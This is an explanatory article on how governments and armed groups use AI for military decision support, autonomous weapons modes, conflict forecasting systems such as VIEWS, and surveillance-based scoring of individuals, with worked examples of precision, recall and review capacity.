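# AI prediction and automated threat response in the security decisions of governments and armed groups

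## What these systems do and how they enter a decision

Governments and armed groups use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast violence, pick suspects out of surveillance data, draw up lists of targets and respond to attacks. An armed group is an organised armed force that is not part of a state, such as an insurgent or terrorist organisation. Most of this software informs a person, who then decides. Some of it acts without human approval, mainly to defend against missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for people to deliberate.

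A duty officer at a military base gets a phone call saying that a white truck on the road to the gate is carrying explosives. Suppose that the truck is ten minutes away and that most such calls turn out to be false. The officer can ignore the call, send a patrol, close the road or order the guards to fire.

Software can enter a security decision at four points. It can collect data, putting road camera footage, a truck's number plate and earlier reports about the truck on one screen. It can predict, giving a probability that the truck is carrying a bomb. It can recommend, for instance by ranking sending a patrol above closing the road. And it can act, by dropping a barrier or firing a gun. An officer who receives a recommendation must check reasoning they did not see, which is often harder than working out what the collected data means.

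*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) similarly sorts the software into systems that describe, predict or prescribe, and adds that many do more than one of these. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, written by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives a battlefield example. A simple system labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more ambitious one reports 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and advises striking it with long-range artillery. The second system's single output combines separate judgements about whose tank it is, whether it threatens anyone and whether artillery is the right weapon.

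How the software reaches its answer also affects whether a user can understand it. Older tools follow rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer from the same inputs, and a user can follow the calculation. Machine-learning tools derive their rules from examples. They can handle problems that nobody could write rules for, but the user may be unable to tell why the tool produced a given output.

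### Six functions

Real products bundle many of these tasks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), define a military decision-support system by six functions:

- Ingest: take in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, supply records and even social media, and link them in one constantly updated store.
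- Generate: turn that store into information for one person's job, such as a list of likely threats for an artillery officer.
- Enable: let users build their own displays, reports and ways of working.
- Automate: carry out the routine steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending the orders.
- Share: pass the store, or the permitted part of it, to other authorised users.
- Interface: exchange data directly with other military systems, so that nobody retypes it.

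The two researchers acknowledge that the literature has no single clear definition, and they used the Maven Smart System, the US military's best-known targeting software, as their baseline. Their list is still useful because it shows that only one item, "generate", resembles what most people picture as AI advice. Some of the benefit comes from the more routine items. US air planners have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides that fall out of sync, and a version error can kill civilians or friendly troops. Software that spares planners from retyping these lists improves their decisions even if it predicts nothing.

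In Maven, once a person gives approval, the software automatically sends the target data and firing orders to artillery units. That approval may be the last time anyone on the staff handles the decision.

### Who has to say yes

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations, leaving the formal decision to that person. An automatic response is an action a system takes against a detected threat without waiting for a person to approve it. The same component can do either job. Recognition software supports a decision when it draws a box around a truck for a duty officer, and produces an automatic response when it is connected to a gun that fires on whatever is in the box. Air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis have offered operators an automatic mode since the 1980s.

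Specialists describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches and can stop an action, but the system can act without approval. With no person in either role, the system chooses and strikes targets by itself once somebody has switched it on.

The US Department of Defense uses different terms in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons (DoD, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Classing it as autonomous makes sense because it can fire even when the operator isn't watching.

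Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the supervised one, and shows how loosely both fit real weapons. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can run a whole mission by itself, but an operator makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The level of human involvement is therefore partly a setting that a commander can change without modifying the drone. A person's choice of target can also become outdated. An operator may send drones after a particular formation of tanks, which DoD allows as a "specific target group", and the formation may scatter twenty minutes later. It is unclear whether a drone that then goes after individual tanks in the area is still attacking something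 a person chose.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the US government has deliberately left open. It is commonly misread as requiring a human in the loop, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that this phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The directive covers weapons, though it is also commonly thought to govern all military AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, object that it leaves out the software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026. The definitions above are from the 2023 text.

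None of these categories measures how well the person does the job. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement. Meaningful human review is a stricter standard because it requires the reviewer to have the time, information and authority to find an error and stop the action. An officer who has ten seconds to approve an action is in the loop but lacks the time for meaningful review.

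### Counting right and wrong flags

Judging a predictive system requires counting both its false alarms and the threats it misses. Suppose callers report 100 trucks over a year, 10 of which carry bombs. Software scores every truck from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of searches for something rare.

| | Carries a bomb | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
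| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

In an example with 100 cases, 10 are bombs, and the system flags 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 harmless cases. The base rate is the share of all cases that belong to the class sought, here 10%. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 17, or 47%.

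When one truck in ten carries a bomb, software that catches eight bombs in ten and clears nine harmless trucks in ten is still wrong in more than half of its alarms, because harmless trucks are so much more numerous. Precision is even lower when bombs are rarer. If only 10 trucks in 1,000 carried bombs, the same software would flag 8 of them along with 99 harmless trucks, and its precision would drop to about 7%. A developer's figure for overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. With bombs in one truck in ten, the software is right about 89 trucks in 100, but a rule of never flagging anything would be right about 90.

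The threshold is the score above which the system flags a case, in this example 50. If the base raises it to 80, the software might flag only 6 trucks, 5 of them correctly. Precision would rise to 83%, but recall would fall to 50%, so the software would miss five bombs instead of two. The right setting depends on what happens after a truck is flagged. The nine wrong flags at a threshold of 50 would mean nine wasted trips if a patrol inspects each truck, but nine dead drivers if the guards open fire.

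### The targeting cycle and Boyd's loop

Armed forces organise attacks as a repeated sequence in which they find a target, identify it, approve it, strike it and assess the result. They call this the targeting cycle, or the kill chain. A proposal to add a person or object to the target list is called a nomination, and it can come from an analyst or software.

The cycle can be slow. For planned air strikes, the US military works to a 72-hour timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list its overlapping stages: 12 hours to turn the commander's guidance into direction, 24 to develop and nominate targets, 30 to choose weapons and allocate aircraft, and 6 to write the orders. After that, the aircraft fly and analysts assess the damage. Planners spend much of the time matching each target to a suitable weapon, each weapon to an aircraft and a qualified crew, and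 each aircraft to its tankers and escorts, so one late change affects the whole plan. A separate process handles targets that appear without warning, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. One of the two researchers saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly get frustrated with the delay.

The theory behind the wish for speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a continuous loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing means gathering information, and orienting means making sense of it. The commander then chooses a course of action, and the force carries it out and begins again. Forces can use AI at each step, most obviously to sort data in the first two and propose options in the third.

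Militaries think the side that finishes the loop first wins, because each action changes the situation its opponent is still trying to understand. If a convoy moves every ten minutes and its enemy needs fifteen to decide on a strike, every strike lands where the convoy used to be. The slower side falls further behind with each round. The argument is sound only if the faster side has oriented itself correctly. A force that mistakes a refugee convoy for a military one gains nothing by striking it sooner.

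### Better and faster

Advocates of these systems often claim both that AI improves decisions and that it speeds them up. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command during the 2026 strikes on Iran, wrote in March of that year that advanced AI tools can reduce work that takes hours and sometimes days to seconds, and that humans always make the final decision to shoot.

There is strong evidence that AI tools can produce plans faster than people. In DASH-2, a US Air Force exercise in planning strikes, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all of the AI plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). Quality improved in the next exercise, DASH-3. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the AI systems took under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable,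 while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. These viability figures compare the best AI system with typical human performance. They also measure only whether the force could carry out a plan, not whether the target was the right one.

Speed and quality can rise together outside the military as well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check court cases. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time they spent on each legal requirement fell by about a quarter. But a court file doesn't change during review and usually contains the answer, while a commander often has to wait for missing information.

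A race to finish the decision loop discourages waiting. The ICRC notes that military practice recognises "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties, and that time pressure can keep people from comparing sources. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, cites studies in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to observe beforehand, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. Relying on a machine's advice, or its silence, more than its accuracy warrants is usually called automation bias.

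Then there is plain arithmetic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, states a condition for real review:

$$V \times L \le C$$

V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the time needed to review one item, and C is the reviewers' total time. Three reviewers working eight hours each have 1,440 minutes a day (C). If a nomination takes 20 minutes to check properly (L), they can check 72 a day. If software produces 300 a day (V), they must either leave 228 unchecked or spend an average of less than five minutes on each. If the share of wrong nominations stays the same, four times as many nominations will include four times as many wrong ones.

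*US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the US struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. If one check took 20 minutes, checking every target once would take about 42 eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that, particularly if it had prepared many of the targets in advance, so the total alone does not show that review was cursory. Judging that would require knowing how long someone spent on each target, and when.

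Even with enough time, a reviewer may lack an independent view. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a case in which software ranks targets and an analyst picks one. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead. The software offers a bomb with a larger blast and a new estimate of harm to civilians. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the target's escape against that harm. This is a good use of the system because the trade-off is visible and three people consider it. But the ranking, the options and the estimate all come from the same software, and because the target is about to move, the three have limited time to check the estimate against anything else.

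Faster software could leave people more time for review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that it could allocate aircraft to targets in minutes, and that with human review and revision this stage might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. Whether decisions improve depends on whether commanders keep those hours for review. The two researchers list pressure to cut time and people as a risk, because AI does not speed up every step equally. Once the other steps take minutes, human review is the slowest part of the cycle and the next place to look for cuts.

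## Forecasting where violence will break out

An early warning is a forecast that violence is likely in a given place and period, issued so that others can act before it starts. A forecast of war can reach officials months before fighting begins, which gives them far more time to check it than they would have with a list of targets. Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run one of the most open examples, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). It scores places rather than individuals, forecasting deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, and the researchers publish both the forecasts and the code.

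### Choosing what to predict

People who build a warning system must first decide what to predict. One option is onset, the start of a conflict where there was none. Diplomats would probably find that most useful, but there have been few onsets to learn from. Predicting the number of deaths uses more of the historical data and also covers wars that get worse. A defence ministry may want a narrower prediction, such as the chance that one particular state will attack. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to compute that chance for nuclear war.

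VIEWS predicts deaths using counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which sorts deadly events into three types. State-based violence has a government on at least one side. Non-state violence is fighting between groups such as rival militias, and one-sided violence is the killing of civilians by a government or an organised group. The forecasting competition that VIEWS ran in 2023/24 covered only state-based deaths, so a model could score well without predicting massacres of civilians.

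The builders also choose how large an area each forecast covers. A forecast for the whole of Nigeria does not tell an aid agency where in the country to store food, so VIEWS also divides the map into squares of half a degree, about 55 km across at the equator. In areas this small, violence is extremely rare in any given month. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, found no state-based deaths in 87% of monthly records for countries and 99% of those for squares. In Africa and the Middle East, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, found that fewer than 0.4% of squares had any deaths in an average month, so a program that always forecast peace would be right about more than 99.6% of them.

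A one-month forecast is usually more accurate than a three-year one. It leaves enough time to move food or evacuate staff, but rarely enough to negotiate a settlement. The time researchers need to collect data shortens the lead time further. In the VIEWS competition, forecasts for July 2024 had to rely on records that ended in April.

### The record of past violence

An event dataset lists violent incidents with the date, place and estimated number of deaths for each. UCDP's researchers compile theirs mostly from news reports. VIEWS predicts UCDP's future counts, using a second dataset from the monitoring group ACLED as one of its predictors. Other predictors include population, terrain, climate, natural resources, political institutions and the economy.

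Mittermaier and colleagues review research on errors in these datasets. When an event is recorded, its location and death toll are usually accurate enough for a 55 km square. The amount of violence that goes unrecorded is much harder to estimate. It depends on whether reporters can reach the area, whether editors think the story is worth running, and sometimes which side a news outlet favours.

Missing events distort both the forecasts and the measure of their accuracy, because researchers draw the training data and the test data from the same record. Suppose a militia cuts the phone network in a district and kills 200 people, and no journalist hears of it. The model is then trained on data that show the district as peaceful. If it forecasts peace there, the researchers mark the forecast as correct. No score based on the same dataset can reveal the error, so a careful user would compare the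 forecasts with an independent source, such as hospital records or refugee interviews.

### Fitting a model without showing it the future

Mittermaier and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich entered the VIEWS competition with a two-stage model. The first stage estimates the chance that anyone will die in a given square and month. The second is trained only on squares where people did die, and estimates how many people would die if anyone did. The team then combines the two, so if the first stage gives a 3% chance of deaths, 3% of the final forecast consists of death tolls from the second stage and the other 97% is zeros.

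Both stages use decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions such as "did anyone die here in the past six months?" A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its data. A random forest, one of the methods the team tried, builds many trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions, so the errors from those patterns partly cancel out.

The main risk at this point is letting information from the future leak into the model. The team trained a separate model for each distance ahead. To forecast December 2018 from data ending in October 2017, a model has to look 14 months ahead, so each training example must pair one month's data with the outcome 14 months later. The last usable example therefore pairs data from August 2016 with the outcome in October 2017. Later examples would have included events that a forecaster in October 2017 could not have known about.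 The model's test scores would have been too high, and users would have discovered this only once the system was running.

### Scoring a forecast that is a range of possibilities

Hegre and colleagues argue that a single predicted death toll hides what officials most need to know. They compare two forecasts that both average 1.2 deaths. One gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, while the other gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. Only the first includes a possible catastrophe. They asked competitors for a full distribution, meaning a probability for every possible death toll, which each team could submit as up to 1,000 simulated outcomes.

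Their main scoring rule is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\right)^2\,dx$$

Here y is the number of people who actually died, and F(x) is the probability the forecast gave to x deaths or fewer. The term $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise, which is the forecast someone who knew the death toll would have made. The rule squares the difference between F(x) and this term for each possible death toll x, then adds up the squares. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

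The ranking of two forecasters can depend on how much war occurred in the test period, as an example from Hegre and colleagues shows. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of none and a 50% chance of 120. Lower scores are better. If nobody dies, A scores 0.1² × 101, or about 1, and B scores 0.5² × 120, or 30. If 101 people die, A scores about 82 and B scores 30 again. Over one peaceful case and one violent case, the vaguer forecast B wins, with an average of 30 against 41. But if 87% of cases are peaceful, as in the real data for countries, A wins with an average of about 11.5 against B's 30.

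The CRPS also gives a lot of weight to large wars, because it measures error in deaths. The organisers therefore added two secondary measures. One uses only the probability that the forecast gave to the range of death tolls containing the true figure. The other gives better scores to narrow 90% intervals and penalises those that miss the true figure. A good forecast should also be calibrated, so that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

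### The 2023/24 challenge and its baselines

The German foreign ministry funded the VIEWS competition, which drew 24 models from 13 teams. The teams had to forecast violence for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also had to forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October, because a single year contains too few wars to separate good models from lucky ones. The teams submitted their final forecasts in June 2024. A preprint by Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, described every model that July, at the start of the forecast year, so nobody could adjust a method after seeing the outcome.

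A complicated model is only useful if it predicts better than a simple rule. The organisers published country-level scores for several such rules. The table shows the CRPS for three of the six test years and the average for all six.

| Simple rule | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will die anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Every month will be like the last one on record | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
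| The coming year will resemble the country's past 12 months | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Every country will resemble the world's past 20 years | 22.5 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error. The first row, which forecasts no deaths, therefore also gives the average number of deaths per country per month. "Like the last month on record" did well in 2019 and terribly in 2023. Hegre and colleagues attribute its poor results from 2021 onwards to new wars and sudden peaks in deaths. New wars alone cannot explain a score of 679, since a rule that misses a war completely does no worse than forecasting zero. The rule must have forecast an enormous number of deaths that never happened. The likely cause is Ethiopia, where heavy fighting in Tigray continued through October 2022 and a peace agreement followed in early November. The rule would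 have repeated October's death toll in its forecast for every month of 2023. Without 2023, it would have averaged about 54, slightly better than forecasting no deaths.

Using the past 12 months as a range of possibilities avoids much of this problem, and it was the strongest simple rule overall. But it cannot anticipate a first war, because it gives any country that has had 12 months without deaths a 100% chance of peace. For single squares of the map, forecasting no deaths anywhere was very hard to beat. It averaged 0.45, where lower is better, against 0.51 for the 12-month rule, which did better only on the measure based on the probability given to the true range. Adding the neighbouring squares to the 12-month rule improved its average to 0.45 and put it ahead on both secondary measures.

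The 2025 article gives scores for these rules but not for the 24 entries, which the organisers left to a second article and a public leaderboard. The clearest result for an entry comes from its own developers, Mittermaier and colleagues, who report that all three versions of their model beat the simple rules on all three measures, with very few exceptions, for forecasts up to a year ahead. The differences were tiny in absolute terms, as expected when more than 99% of squares are peaceful. The team ran a simulation and concluded that these differences probably reflect sizeable improvements in places with conflict.

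Most models did worse in an earlier VIEWS competition to predict the change in deaths. On common measures, they scored worse than a rule that always predicted no change, and even sophisticated models failed to anticipate conflict in places that had been peaceful.

### The hard problem

Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, two economists who study conflict forecasting, call predicting new conflicts in peaceful countries the "hard problem". Past violence predicts future violence well because fighters stay armed, grievances last, trade and investment leave, and some people profit from the war and obstruct peace. *The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) cites research that finds traces of this effect as long as 25 years after a conflict. Forecasters have no such history to go on in peaceful countries, yet prevention could save the most there.

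An average score can hide a failure to predict new wars. Suppose 10 of 100 countries are at war, and next month nine of those wars continue, one ends, and a new one begins elsewhere. The rule "next month will be like this month" flags the 10 countries already at war. Nine of those 10 predictions are right, so its precision is 90%, and it catches nine of next month's 10 wars, so its recall is also 90%. Its accuracy over all countries is 98%. But its recall for new wars is zero, and the nine correct predictions required only knowing which countries were already at war. A buyer should therefore ask for separate recall and precision figures for places that have been peaceful for several years.

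Mittermaier and colleagues compared their models with the simple rules in countries and years with at least some violence, and the models clearly did better. This result should be read with the same care, because those cases mix new conflicts with old ones, and old ones are much more common. The comparison shows that the models are better at predicting how and where a war will develop, which is useful to an aid agency, but it leaves open how much they help predict first outbreaks. The team notes that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt there.

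Many known causes of war change slowly. Poverty and weak institutions may distinguish a dangerous country from a safe one, but they look almost the same in the month before a war as they did five years earlier. Mueller and Rauh used newspapers to find indicators that change faster. ConflictForecast, the model that they and two colleagues entered in the VIEWS challenge, condenses more than six million articles into 15 topics and combines changes in those topics with conflict history. More coverage of topics such as the army and the courts can then raise the forecast for a country with no recent deaths. The method is weaker below the national level, because newspapers concentrate on national events and may barely mention a remote district.

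### What the newest models add

Several models from 2025 and 2026 extract more information from the record of past violence. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) treats monthly maps of deaths like frames of a film and trains a neural network, HydraNet, to predict the next frames. HydraNet learns for itself how a neighbouring war affects a square on the map, which earlier modellers had to specify by hand, for instance by adding a variable for nearby fighting. It predicts both the chance and the scale of all three UCDP types of violence up to 36 months ahead. Running it many times with parts of the network randomly switched off gives a range of forecasts instead of one.

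von der Maase reports that HydraNet outperformed the best previous systems on data from Africa and the Middle East, using nothing except past conflict. The test period ended before 2020, so it did not include the wars in Tigray or Sudan. A network of this kind can anticipate violence spreading into a quiet district from the next one. It has little to work with when a whole region has been at peace.

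The same researcher's other 2025 paper forecasts violence from past violence alone, using Gaussian processes to fit smooth curves to it over time and space and extend them into the future. On African data for 2015 to 2017, the forecasts nearly matched those of the best version of VIEWS at the time, which used hundreds more variables, and beat them for the first three months. Their AUC was 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen square with violence received a higher score than a randomly chosen peaceful one 93% of the time. Their average precision, which averages the share of correct flags over different thresholds, was only 0.27. The AUC makes the forecasts look better than they would to an official acting on the flags, most of which would be false.

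Conformal prediction concerns how far a user can trust a stated range. It produces a set of possible outcomes that should contain the truth at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time, even if the underlying model is partly wrong. In *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) apply it to sequences of states such as peace, escalation and war. Their method adds a possible future, such as two quiet months and then war, to the end of the country's history. It then cuts the combined record into blocks that start with the same state, shuffles the blocks, and checks whether the proposed ending looks unusual compared with the shuffled versions. The final set contains every future that does not look too unusual.

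The hard problem recurs for countries that have always been at peace. Shuffling such a country's history gives back the same history, so the method has almost nothing to compare a future war with. Basarkar and colleagues examine these countries separately because they are common in the data.

A method can also meet a 90% guarantee on average while failing in most violent country-months. If 87% of country-months have no deaths, it could reach 90% by covering all of those and fewer than a quarter of the violent ones. VIEWS researchers have published a version for death tolls that sets the guarantee separately for different levels of violence, which would expose that failure.

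### General AI forecasters

Conflict models are specialised, but general AI forecasters use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search for information and estimate the probability of almost any event. They have improved quickly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in summer 2026.

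The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports that AI models probably now match people with outstanding forecasting records. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

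These tournaments show that AI can gather and weigh evidence about as well as skilled people across a broad mix of questions. They are much weaker evidence of how well it can forecast rare wars. Typical Metaculus questions in spring 2026 asked how many cars Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. If a tournament asked about 100 peaceful countries, each with a 1% chance of war within three months, there would be a 37% chance that no war broke out. In that case, a forecaster who said 0% every time would score better than one who correctly said 1%. It would take many years of such questions to tell the two forecasters apart. Tournaments are also less likely to include a question about a country that nobody is worried about.

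AI systems are still worth trying on the hard problem of forecasting a first war. Advance signs are more likely to appear in local news, speeches and official documents than in a table of past deaths, and an AI can read all of these in many languages. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville describes an AI agent, built by a company he works with, that went through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. He also says that such systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make, and he suspects that using forecasts may be harder than producing accurate ones.

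### When a warning justifies action

Whether to act depends on more than the probability. Let p be the chance of violence without action, C the cost of prevention, e the chance that prevention works and L the loss it would avert. Acting pays on average when:

$$p \times e \times L > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{e \times L}$$

If prevention costs 2 million dollars, works half the time and would avert a loss of 40 million, the threshold for acting is 2 / (0.5 × 40), or 10%. If it works only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 50%. A forecast of 20% would justify action in the first case but not in the second. Evidence on whether mediation or peacekeeping works can therefore matter as much as a better forecast, and it is often harder to get. In a stylised model by Mueller and Rauh, early intervention saved money even when it was fairly ineffective.

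A low threshold means many unnecessary interventions. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings, each giving a country a 15% chance of war, and acts on all of them at a total cost of 200 million. Without intervention, about 15 of the countries would have gone to war. Prevention stops seven or eight of those wars and averts losses of about 300 million, for a net gain of about 100 million. But officials will see peace after 92 or 93 of the 100 warnings. They can't tell which of those countries would have gone to war without intervention, so the whole programme may look like a series of false alarms.

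The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If the true chance behind each warning is 5%, the same policy averts about 100 million in losses and still costs 200 million. A finance ministry can check calibration by grouping past warnings by their stated probability and counting how many came true, after allowing for places where somebody intervened. For outbreaks in peaceful countries, there may be too few cases to tell.

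### From warning to action

Governments often fail to act on correct warnings because the burdens of acting are certain and immediate, while the benefits are uncertain and usually go to another country. The person who believes the warning may also lack the authority to act on it.

On 11 January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled headquarters in New York about an informant who trained militiamen. The informant had told the mission that he had orders to register all the Tutsi in the capital, and that he suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He also offered to reveal a weapons cache, which Dallaire planned to seize. Headquarters refused, saying a raid went beyond the mission's mandate, and told Dallaire to take the information to Rwanda's president and to three Western embassies. The genocide began in April and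 killed roughly 800,000 people. An independent inquiry for the UN concluded in 1999 that the basic failure was a lack of resources and political commitment.

The warning came from a human informant and was far more specific than anything VIEWS produces. It identified the victims, the perpetrators and a place to intervene, and left almost three months to act. Officials doubted the informant's reliability, and the deaths of peacekeepers in Somalia the year before had made them wary of using force. A better forecast would not have removed the limits of the mandate or governments' reluctance to send troops.

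There is little evidence about how statistical forecasts are used. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report to one of the funders of its VIEWS forecasting project, names the British, German and Canadian governments as users for internal planning. It also records more than 5,500 downloads in 2025 from a data platform run by the UN's humanitarian office. PRIO says that it rarely learns how governments use the forecasts, because of political sensitivities, and that it cannot tell which decisions they affect. It still gives VIEWS the top rating for strengthening its partners' early warning and early action, on the grounds that the system is a leading one and free to use. This shows that partners have access to the forecasts, but showing an effect would require a record of what an agency planned before it saw a forecast, what it changed afterwards and what happened next.

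The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is trying to respond to forecasts faster. It is working with VIEWS on a conflict index that would help release money before a food crisis, and on insurance that pays out when an index crosses a level agreed in advance. Officials would then debate the threshold once, before anyone knows which country will need the money, instead of with every warning. A false alarm would waste funds that another crisis may need, while a missed war would leave people without help. Misses are most likely in countries with no recent violence, where an index that relies on past conflict would start low and might cross the threshold only after the fighting had begun.

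## Scoring people and places from surveillance data

Police forces, border agencies and armies score individual people and street corners, while conflict forecasts cover countries or large squares of the map. The scores draw on phone records, cameras, checkpoints and lists of contacts. Agencies tend to act on them much sooner than a foreign ministry acts on a forecast of war. A high score can lead officers to search or arrest someone the same day. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, high scores have led to air strikes on people's homes.

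### How records become a score

The first step is to join the records that belong to one person. An agency may hold a phone's movements, the numbers it has called, camera images of a car's number plate and a list of border crossings. Software links them through details they share, such as a name or an identity number. A mistake here can affect every later step. If a man gives his old phone to his brother and the software links the phone's whole history to the brother, the model scores the brother on years of calls and journeys he never made.

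The software then turns the joined records into features, measurements it can compare across people. *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, gives examples from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Features drawn from messages depend on software that can interpret the language. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Hamas operatives often used "batikh", the Arabic word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and that Unit 8200's software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

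An agency usually has a list of people it believes to be members of a group, but no list of confirmed non-members. Developers therefore often train models with positive-unlabelled learning, in which the people on the list are the positive examples and everyone else is unlabelled. The model learns which features distinguish the people on the list, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble them. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) identified this method in a 2023 talk by Unit 8200's head of data science about a tool "for finding new terrorists".

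The method has two weaknesses. The known members are the ones who were noticed, perhaps because they were careless with their phones, so the model may learn to find careless members and miss the rest. The developers can also only estimate the false-positive rate, because nobody knows which of the unlabelled people are innocent.

Finally, somebody sets the threshold.

### Ten thousand members among two million adults

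Suppose an agency scores 2,000,000 adults, of whom 10,000 belong to an armed group, using a model with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The model flags 8,000 of the members. It also flags 19,900 of the other 1,990,000 adults. Precision is 8,000 out of 27,900, or about 29%, so about seven in ten of the people flagged are not members.

In general:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

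Here r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false-positive rate. When members are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so a buyer can compare f with r × b. In this example r × b is 0.4% and the false-positive rate is 1%, so most of the people flagged are non-members. A model with the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag only 1,990 non-members, and its precision would be about 80%.

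As in the truck-bomb example, a higher threshold raises precision but misses more real cases. These settings for the first model are invented but plausible:

| Threshold | Members flagged | Members missed | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1,000 | 59,700 | 13% |
| Middle | 8,000 | 2,000 | 19,900 | 29% |
| High | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,990 | 72% |

Even the high threshold leaves more than one flag in four wrong.

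A second check can help a great deal if it uses different evidence. Suppose analysts investigate all 27,900 people flagged at the middle threshold, confirming 90% of the real members and clearing 90% of the others. That leaves 7,200 members and 1,990 others, a precision of 78%. An analyst who rereads the same phone records would clear far fewer of the others, because the records that led the model to flag them wrongly would mislead the analyst too.

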